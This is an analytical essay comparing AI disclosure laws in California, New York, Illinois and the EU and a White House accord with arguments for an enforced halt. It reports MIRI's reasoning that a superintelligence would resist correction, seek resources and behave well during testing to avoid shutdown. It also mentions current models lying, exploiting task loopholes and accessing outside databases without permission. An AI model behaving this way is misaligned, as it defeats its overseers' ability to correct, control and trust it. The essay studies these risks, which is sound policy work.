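# Are transparency and reporting rules enough if transformative AI arrives within years?

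## What disclosure rules require, and what they leave to developers

AI disclosure rules are laws that make developers publish safety information or report it to a public body. California's has applied since January 2026, similar laws in New York and Illinois start on January 1, 2027, and the European Union has its own, broader rules. People who want AI development to pause, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, think such laws are far too weak because they record the danger without stopping it. They believe only an internationally enforced halt, or hard limits on computing power, would be adequate. Supporters of disclosure answer that governments need to see a danger before they can act on it. Much of this disagreement depends on what the laws let anyone do.

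The danger comes from AI far more capable than an ordinary chatbot. Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, for instance by automating most research. Superintelligence is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A system could be transformative without being superintelligent. Forecasts of when either will arrive range from a few years to several decades.

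Whether the laws cover a developer depends mainly on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, used to train a model. California and New York both set the threshold at 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100, a chip that many developers train on, performs at most roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 100,000 of them running at 40% of that speed would reach the threshold in about a month. Compute is only an indirect measure of danger, but developers can estimate it before training starts, when they can't yet estimate what the finished model will be able to do.

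### Four kinds of measure

"AI regulation" covers measures that work in different ways. Published plans and model reports describe how a developer tests for danger and what it found. Incident reporting rules require a developer to tell an authority about specified dangerous events by a set deadline. A voluntary framework is a policy that a developer publishes, and can change, on which risks it tests for and what it will do about them. A binding limit forbids an activity, such as a training run above a set size, whatever the developer discloses.

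California now requires the largest developers to follow the frameworks they used to publish by choice. This gives a company's own promises some legal force, though the company can still rewrite them. One way to compare the force of this and other measures is to ask whether anyone can use them to stop a training run or a release.

### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training that adjusts an existing model), so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. Most of the law's duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one whose combined revenue with its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar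 year.

A large developer has to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework covering ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it would treat a model as capable of catastrophe, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, its security for unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy) and the risks of models it uses in-house. The act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The model must have contributed by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The act does not set how high any threshold should be or which safeguards are good enough. A framework with very lax thresholds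 would seem to satisfy it, provided the developer described its approach and followed it.

SB 53 comes closest to stopping a release by requiring developers to follow their own frameworks. If a developer's framework rules out releasing any model that fails a certain bioweapons test, releasing one anyway breaks the law. But the developer can change the framework first without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

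Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller company's report covers basic product information, such as the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Because the report can come out at the same time as the model, there is no waiting period in which an official could read it and object. The developer may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the redactions where it can and keep the full text for five years.

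A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The act defines these incidents largely in terms of death or injury. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office reviews the reports and may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but it has no further role. The reports are exempt from public-records law. The public gets an anonymized, aggregated summary each year, with the first due by January 1, 2027.

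A company may run its strongest models internally for months before it sells them, and a report tied to release comes too late for that period. SB 53 covers this period by requiring each large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies.

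All of these requirements depend on what the company reports about itself, except for the whistleblower rules, which are narrow. They protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents; everyone else has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Protected employees may go to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers also have to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The whistleblower provisions are the only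 part of the act that mentions an injunction, and a court order under them would protect the employee's position without affecting the model.

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its publishing or reporting duties, makes a materially misleading statement about them, or fails to follow its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. For the smallest company in this class, the maximum per violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty clause applies only to large developers. A well-funded laboratory with nothing yet on sale could train a model using far more than 10^26 operations, owe the state incident reports, and face no fine under this clause for withholding them.

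Nobody can use SB 53 to stop a training run or a release. The act requires no approval for either, and no notice before training begins. An Attorney General might still seek a court order under other laws, which the act leaves in place. SB 1047, a stronger California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have forbidden developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A California State Assembly analysis described SB 53 as much narrower than that bill and "very light-touch", with transparency as the means of ensuring safety.

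### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* had a similar history. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version replaced that text with duties modelled on California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

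New York's act has the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's and the same requirements for a framework, a transparency report and quarterly summaries, although the state has to agree to any different schedule. The deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has, which makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging the investigation. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same. Fines rise from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for each later one. The act has no whistleblower section of its own.

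In New York, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. This requirement resembles a licence and covers training as well as release, but it sets no safety test. The statement identifies the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contact persons, and a company that has filed and paid appears free to train and release what it likes. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* puts the penalty for filing failures at $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, or $365,000 for a full year. The new state office that runs the scheme can make rules and might ask for more information, but a rule that forbade a dangerous release would go well beyond the duties in the statute.

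New York opened the act's registration portal on November 10, 2026, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported, and the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit a week later. A new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced systems independently and help the state review companies' frameworks. This could give officials their own assessment of the systems, which California's scheme does not provide for. It is unclear how the state would act against a company that never registers; a spokesperson declined to give details, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

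Unlike the other two states, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit them every year, starting January 1, 2028. The law, SB 315, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) dates to July 6, 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. As in New York, developers must report an incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives are at imminent risk. The 72-hour reports go to both the state's emergency agency and its Attorney General, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

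The audit is weaker than it sounds. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor tests compliance with the section of the law on frontier AI frameworks, then writes a report on whether the developer complied, with recommendations. This can catch a company that ignores its own plan, but a company that faithfully carries out a poor plan could pass. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes enforcement as civil penalties on New York's scale, which only the Illinois Attorney General can seek. If transformative AI is a few years off, a fair part of that time will have passed before the first audit in 2028.

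### The European Union

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU's AI Act with the California and New York laws as rules under which developers assess and disclose risks. That description fits the Act's everyday duties, which require providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if it is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. Its provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

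The EU's enforcement powers set it apart from the American states. The duty to reduce risks already goes beyond disclosure, and Article 93 also lets the Commission request that a provider restrict a model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider does not comply, Article 101 lets the Commission fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million. The duties began to apply in August 2025 and the power to fine in August 2026.

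The Commission can therefore stop a release, at least inside the EU, but the Act contains no express power to halt a training run. Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. If a developer trained a model in Texas and kept it for its own researchers, the Commission would have little to restrict.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of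 this. The monitoring is meant to ensure, among other things, that models do not break into outside computer systems.

The accord thus covers training, which the state laws mostly leave alone, but it is by far the weakest of the five as law. It sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A board committee could halt a release, but it could have done that before the accord. The signatories conceded that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. An executive order of June 2026 is no firmer. It encourages developers to give the government 30 days' access to a model before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive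 order after postponement last month* (2026).

| Measure | Start | Highest penalty | Can anyone stop a training run? | Can anyone stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Not on safety grounds | Not on safety grounds |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | No power reported | No power reported |
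| EU AI Act | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 3% of turnover or €15 million | No express power | Yes, on the EU market |
| White House accord | September 2026 | None | Only the company | Only the company |

The federal government could still change the rules in the American rows. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, but at the end of November 2026 the main federal attempts to override those laws had come from the executive branch, not from a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, began in July as a ban on new state obligations in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19 its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws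 survive. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), her version would also require disclosure and audits where AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

Those are still disclosure rules. But in the same month the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, asked Congress for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Even that proposal, as Lau and colleagues describe it, covers deployment, not training.

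## The pause advocates' argument, premise by premise

People who want a halt to AI development think the main defect of disclosure rules is that they let nobody stop a dangerous training run. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence may arrive within years.
2. Nobody knows how to make it safe.
3. Failure would be irreversible.
4. Disclosure prevents harm only if someone with the power to stop a project uses it.
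5. Competition keeps each developer from stopping alone.
6. Governments would respond too late.
7. If one country stopped, developers elsewhere would carry on.

They conclude that only an internationally enforced halt is adequate.

### Who makes the argument

MIRI accepts all seven premises. ControlAI, a nonprofit founded and run by Andrea Miotti, takes much the same view and lobbies legislators in several countries for a ban on superintelligence. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. According to its *Theory of Change*, PauseAI doesn't expect any company or country to pause on its own, because whoever develops a new AI first stands to gain so much money or power. It wants a treaty instead, and cites the bans on blinding laser weapons and CFCs as precedents.

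The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 has much wider support. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. A signatory must believe that superintelligence is possible and not yet safe to build, but could hold any view about disclosure laws. The Statement is also narrower than PauseAI's proposal, since it would prohibit a kind of system that nobody has built yet, while PauseAI would stop work on the systems that companies are developing today.

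Some signatories go further than the text. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), written for the defence think tank RUSI, former British defence secretary Des Browne argues that the UK's AI Security Institute cannot protect the country. The institute does research and tests companies' models on a voluntary basis, which he thinks is no defence against anyone who builds a superintelligence.

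### Why they expect a catastrophe

The advocates' argument requires only a serious possibility that superintelligence will come soon. MIRI writes in *The Problem* that it would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* also warns of superintelligence in the next few years. In *We are closer to AI extinction than we think*, Miotti points to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can independently find and exploit critical security flaws in every major operating system.

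The claim that nobody can make such a system safe starts from how developers train AI models. They use an automated process that adjusts up to trillions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, rather than writing a goal into the model. No one can reliably read those numbers to find out what the model will pursue in a new situation. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans for reproducing but left them with a taste for sweet and fatty food that helped them reproduce only while such food was scarce.

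MIRI then argues that any AI able to finish long and difficult projects must keep steering towards some outcome despite obstacles. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the AI stays switched on and gains more resources. A superintelligence with an unintended goal would therefore tend to resist correction and compete with people for control. It would also have a reason to behave well during testing, while its developers could still shut it down, so good test results would be weak evidence that it was safe.

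*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the failures of existing models as evidence. Users can still trick models into producing forbidden outputs, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. These failures are good evidence that developers have incomplete control over current models, but weaker evidence that a superintelligence would try to disempower humanity. MIRI relies on its theoretical argument about goals to support that claim, and experts disagree widely about how hard the problem will be.

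The irreversibility premise distinguishes superintelligence from other dangerous technology. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive even an unprecedented catastrophe from AI-assisted weapons or war, but if a system permanently took control, nobody would be in a position to fix the mistake. Engineers usually improve a design by studying how earlier versions failed, and incident reporting helps them do so. But MIRI expects the first real test of a method for controlling superintelligence to come when the system has a chance to take over, which would be too late to learn from a failure.

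### Why reports would not be enough

ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* says, "Detection without enforcement is insufficient." ControlAI illustrates the disclosure premise with organizations such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Even if the tests work perfectly and METR tells the company or a government that a model is dangerous, the company can ignore the report and carry on.

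The premise is too strong. A report can prevent harm without anyone stopping a project, for example by leading the developer to fix a fault or add a safeguard. For superintelligence, the premise holds only if no fix is available, so it depends on the earlier claim that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe. For more ordinary dangers, such as a model that helps criminals write malware, the premise is often false.

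Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, gave five reasons why voluntary frameworks could not deal with extinction risk. One was that nobody enforced the frameworks, which California's SB 53 has since partly addressed. They also objected that the frameworks did not commit companies to a particular response when a test found danger, and SB 53 still leaves that choice to the developer.

The other complaints still apply. A developer can go ahead unless testers show that its model is dangerous, while companies in other high-risk industries usually have to show that a project is safe. Nobody has safeguards known to control a superintelligence, and nobody has a complete set of tests for dangerous abilities. A disclosure law can reveal these last two problems but can't solve them.

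The advocates argue that governments would respond too late. Scher and colleagues say that AI that automates AI research might lead to substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years. Once someone has trained a model that is dangerous to run, banning training is no longer enough, and governments have to control the model's use as well. MIRI adds that the economy will become more dependent on AI, which raises the cost of shutting it down, and that even clear evidence of danger might not produce the political will to stop.

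### The race between developers

Lord Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (2026), says that each AI company feels compelled to speed up because its competitors are doing so. He notes that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part because the race would happen without him. They describe developers who worry about catastrophe as stuck in a collective action problem, in which each acts in its own interest and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

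An example with two developers, A and B, and invented numbers shows how this can happen. If only one races, it gains 20 and the other loses 20. Each would lose 100 in a disaster. The chance of disaster is 8% if one developer races and 10% if both do. If A races alone, it can expect 20 − 8 = 12, while B can expect −20 − 8 = −28. If both race, neither gets ahead and each can expect −10. The table gives A's result first.

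| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 0, 0 | −28, 12 |
| **A races** | 12, −28 | −10, −10 |

If B stops, A gets 12 by racing instead of 0, and if B races, A gets −10 instead of −28, so A does better by racing either way. The same is true for B, so both race and get −10, though they could have had 0 by stopping together. If A stopped alone, it would give up its position and reduce the danger by only two percentage points.

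A higher risk changes the incentives. Suppose the chance of disaster is 30% with one developer racing and 35% with both. Racing alone is now worth 20 − 30 = −10, so A prefers to stop if B stops. But if B races, A gets −35 by racing and −50 by stopping, so it races too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both developers would like to stop if each can be sure the other will too, which is roughly the position Hassabis described. Good verification might be enough to get both to stop. In the lower-risk version, a developer gains by cheating even when it knows its rival has stopped, so someone has to punish cheating.

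Real developers disagree about the risk. In this example, a developer that estimates it at 5% would want to race even if everyone else stopped, which is a good reason to enforce a halt rather than rely on agreement.

MIRI thinks that if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods, everyone dies, including the winner of the race. If all developers believed this, they would have little reason to race, so the competition premise depends on some of them not believing it. Yet campaigners also argue, as Browne does in his RUSI commentary, that governments could agree to a ban because no state gains from a technology that nobody can control. This argument is compatible with the competition premise if governments and companies don't yet believe in the danger but can be persuaded of it.

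Countries face the same problem as companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both estimates are for matching today's leading developers, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how much longer superintelligence would take. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, adds in *Keep the Future Human* that developers can generally get around a local ban by moving.

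A country may still be right to go first. Browne wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition for a global ban.

### MIRI's four scenarios

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. Barnett and Scher wrote it for MIRI's Technical Governance Team, and it is the group's fullest explanation of why it prefers a halt.

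In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere, then use this "off switch" to stop frontier development, potentially for decades. In the US National Project, the American government races to build superintelligence first and uses it to gain control over AI development worldwide. Light-Touch leaves development to private companies with little government intervention. In Threat of Sabotage, great powers keep each other's AI weak by threatening to attack any project that goes too far. These attacks could range from hacking to destroying data centres.

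Barnett and Scher rate each scenario on four dangers. One is "lock-in", in which the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
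| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are the authors' judgements, which they say follow mainly from the general descriptions of the scenarios. This favours the halt, because its row describes a world in which countries have managed to coordinate, and the difficulty of getting there is listed separately as a drawback. The ratings are therefore better evidence that a working halt would be good than that trying for one is the best policy.

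Disclosure rules fall under the Light-Touch scenario, in which Barnett and Scher include audits, government inspections and mandatory safety frameworks. MIRI's *Summary* of the paper still described the world of April 2026 as similar to Light-Touch, three months after California's law took effect.

Barnett and Scher object to Light-Touch partly because companies would probably release very capable models openly, which would help terrorists make biological weapons. Supporters of "defensive acceleration" hope to counter this by developing protective technology faster, but Barnett and Scher expect some weapons to remain much easier to make than to defend against. They also expect foreign governments to steal models from poorly secured companies, which would intensify the race. They doubt governments will stay out of AI for long once it affects military power.

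Their deeper objection is that they can't see how Light-Touch ends safely. It might end with one country or company getting far enough ahead to impose control on everyone else, with defensive technology good enough to make other people's AI harmless, or with countries agreeing to monitor each other while they slowly build more capable systems. AI keeps advancing in all three cases, so each ends well only if alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its developers intend, turns out to be fairly easy. An agreement that allowed progress but banned misaligned AI would also need a reliable way to tell whether an AI is misaligned, and no such method exists.

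The verdict on Light-Touch therefore depends heavily on how hard alignment is. Someone who thought alignment was manageable could accept most of Barnett and Scher's analysis and still prefer light regulation with better security and some limits on open release. Barnett and Scher also allow that companies in a Light-Touch world might notice the danger, gather evidence of it and push for a halt.

### Where the advocates differ

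The advocates disagree most about the probability of disaster. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% without an aggressive near-term policy response. Hinton has called 10% within 20 years a reasonable figure to give governments, but said in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was above 50%. In 2023, Bengio put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI at 20%. These figures cover different outcomes and periods, so they aren't strictly comparable. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour base their argument on a "significant risk" of extinction, which is compatible with any of these estimates.

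They also want different kinds of halt. MIRI thinks solving alignment could easily take several generations of researchers, and its draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues say a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. PauseAI and the Statement set conditions for ending a halt but no dates. Miotti and Wasil's 2023 proposal would have banned training above 10^24 FLOP everywhere except in a single multinational laboratory, which could have built more powerful systems once there was compelling evidence that it could do so safely.

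MIRI sees some value in weaker rules. Barnett and Scher say export controls and transparency reporting could make it easier to build an off switch later, and the staged version of the draft agreement starts with transparency and confidence-building. Aguirre goes further in *Keep the Future Human*, proposing that companies operating in the United States register every training run above an estimated 10^25 FLOP with a federal regulator. He pairs this disclosure rule with requirements for AI hardware.

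ControlAI is warier. Miotti and colleagues expect the costs of a ban to push politicians towards half-measures, and they think only an understanding of extinction risk can counter that pressure. They say a vague dislike of AI is insufficient and sometimes harmful. But they also say that basic awareness is the main bottleneck, and that a single honest conversation is often enough to persuade someone. If so, official reports of AI systems escaping human control could help their campaign, though reports of lesser harms might only add to the vague dislike they want to avoid.

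### What the conclusion still needs

The seven premises support the claim that disclosure is insufficient. Publishing reports won't prevent a catastrophe if nobody can make superintelligence safe, failure is permanent, developers won't stop on their own and governments will react too late. A supporter of disclosure laws could accept all of this and still want the laws as a first step.

To show that only a halt is sufficient, the advocates need at least four more premises:

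8. No less drastic measure would reduce the risk enough.
9. Governments could agree on a halt and keep it in force for long enough.
10. Researchers would use the time to make superintelligence safe.
11. The halt would not do as much harm as it prevented.

Barnett and Scher's four scenarios can't establish that every other measure would fail, because they leave some out. None of them closely matches, for instance, a strict national licensing system that would require a developer to prove that a large training run was safe before starting it. Barnett and Scher themselves call the scenarios illustrative and expect reality to mix them.

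Scher and colleagues reject licensing because regulators don't know how to align advanced AI either. But if nobody can make superintelligence safe, no honest applicant could get a licence to build it, so licensing would work as a halt wherever it applied. The stronger objections to licensing are that regulators might approve a model they shouldn't and that other countries might not require licences. An international halt would reduce the first problem by replacing judgements about each model with a fixed limit, but the second would apply to it just as much.

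A shorter pause might also be enough if AI systems could do much of the alignment research themselves. Anthropic is working on this, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did until the company disbanded it. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones may be too dangerous to rely on. They concede that the plan might work with much more caution than developers show today, but call it an irresponsible gamble. Their objection is a reason to prefer a longer halt if one is available, but not proof that a shorter one would fail.

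Barnett and Scher name the political and technical feasibility of a halt as their most important assumptions. ControlAI doesn't claim that success is likely. Miotti and colleagues give themselves roughly a 10% chance of winning an international ban with $50 million a year, and about 30% with around $500 million. On those figures the campaign will probably fail, so the second-best policy matters a good deal. MIRI's answer is to build the off switch now, even if there is no agreement yet to use it.

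The premise that the time would be used well gets less attention than it should. A halt only delays the danger unless alignment research succeeds in the meantime. MIRI itself doubts that even a well-funded crash programme could currently identify solutions that work, because too few people can tell a good proposal from a bad one. That counts against a short pause, but it also makes the outcome of a long one uncertain. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that the halt is "not a complete strategy".

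Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would give up some benefits of AI and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They think the AI race creates more of that risk, since an aligned superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world.

### If the chance of extinction is only 10%

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft agreement calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Scher and colleagues say readers don't have to agree, because even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely that would kill millions of times fewer people. With about eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths.

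Many researchers would not put the risk even as high as 10%. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The other 62% presumably gave a lower figure or none.

A 10% risk would still justify very expensive precautions, but the case for a halt would depend more on the halt's own dangers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attempt at a halt has a 50% chance of working and removes four-fifths of the risk if it does. On average, the attempt would lower a 90% risk by 36 percentage points and a 10% risk by 4. If it also added a 5% chance of a comparable disaster, such as a nuclear war over enforcement, it would be easily worth making when the original risk is 90% and a mistake when it is 10%.

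It also matters why someone believes the risk is 10%. One person might think that alignment is solvable but that a careless company could still get it wrong. Better security, outside audits and licensing could then remove much of the danger, so a halt would not be the only sufficient measure. Another person might think that MIRI is probably mistaken but has a 10% chance of being right about everything. Weaker rules would do little to address her worry, because they would fail if MIRI is right. She could agree that only a halt would work in that case, while thinking that it would probably turn out to have been unnecessary. Her best reason to wait would be the hope that tests and incidents will show whether MIRI is right while there is still time to stop, which MIRI thinks is too dangerous to count on.

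## The case for disclosure rules even when time is short

Tests and incidents can show how dangerous AI is only if people outside the companies learn about them. Supporters of disclosure rules think a short timeline makes disclosure more urgent, since a government that starts gathering information after a crisis may have no time to use it. They can also point out that several disclosure laws already exist, while a halt is only a proposal.

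### California's "trust but verify" approach

The best-known defence of disclosure comes from the group of experts that Governor Newsom convened around the time he vetoed SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) starts from an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may pass rules that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if it waits for better evidence, a sudden jump in AI's abilities may catch society unprepared. The group wants governments to pass rules that generate evidence. Companies, which know the most about their own models, would assess the risks and publish their findings, and independent experts would check them. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations.

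To support this, the group cites companies that hid what they knew. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, but publicly stressed the uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, but the company called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues don't accuse AI companies of similar motives, but they think the companies reveal too little. In a 2024 index, 14 major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduced risks.

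Bommasani and colleagues concede that transparency is "often insufficient" without independent checks. They also discuss "transparency washing", in which disclosure takes the place of real change, and suggest that governments guard against it by planning how they will use the information. SB 53 doesn't require California to take any specific action if a report is alarming.

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a follow-up on how to put SB 53 into practice, by Marta Ziosi and twelve co-authors led by Scott Singer. They find that once-hypothetical risks are now documented. AI models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. Ziosi and her co-authors expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious.

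They call SB 53 a "critical first step" and say California has to strengthen it. The state needs better evaluators and enough information about serious incidents. It also needs a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research completely and might then advance very fast. More immediate decisions include which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports.

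Some contributors have since joined organizations with a stake in the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the 2025 group, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, is at OpenAI. Another author works for the California office that receives the incident reports. These jobs don't make their advice wrong, but their approach relies heavily on trusting the companies.

### How information could lead to restraint

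A government can't restrict dangerous AI projects if it doesn't know who runs them. New York's registration scheme will give the state a list of large developers, and officials in California receive quarterly summaries covering some of the risks from models companies use in-house. Bommasani and colleagues add that this information helps officials decide whether they need new rules and where to concentrate enforcement. A halt would also require governments to know where the computing power is, and the state laws reveal little about that.

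Incident reports can alert regulators to dangers that nobody thought to list in a statute. They can also help other developers, because models often share weaknesses. But companies may not report. Compliance with mandatory reporting is sometimes low in other fields, such as vaccine safety. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes two cases from 2026. OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks legal uncertainty about what companies must report may be partly to blame.

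Bommasani and colleagues say incident reporting works best for risks that companies and regulators both want to reduce. A company has much less reason to report an incident that might lead the government to shut down its project.

Publicity might also change how companies compete. If outsiders verify each developer's safety practices and publish the results, a careless company will attract more scrutiny than a careful one. Bommasani and colleagues hope this will create a "race to the top". The public would probably approve. About three in four Californians told a Carnegie survey that the government should require testing of advanced models, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). But if most people already want stricter rules, a lack of public concern is probably not the main obstacle to passing them.

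Investors are less likely to press for restraint. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so bad news about safety could now lower its share price. But *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) observes that the industry openly admits it may destroy humanity, and that people bought the shares anyway. Shareholders who profit from rapid growth may not want the company to slow down.

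Employees may learn about a danger long before anyone outside the company does. SB 53 lets protected employees sue over retaliation, but private parties can't sue over a developer's other violations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Jason Winshell reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late amendments narrowed the group of people the law protects.

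Courts can hold a company to its own statements under SB 53, but only if the Attorney General finds out that the company has broken them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Outside audits would help, but evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess, which gives them a reason to be lenient.

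Lawsuits can also take far too long. They eventually revealed what tobacco companies knew and led to a settlement that cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. But the companies signed it in 1998, more than 40 years after researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer. A remedy that slow is no use if superintelligence is a few years away and a failure would be permanent.

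### Warning shots

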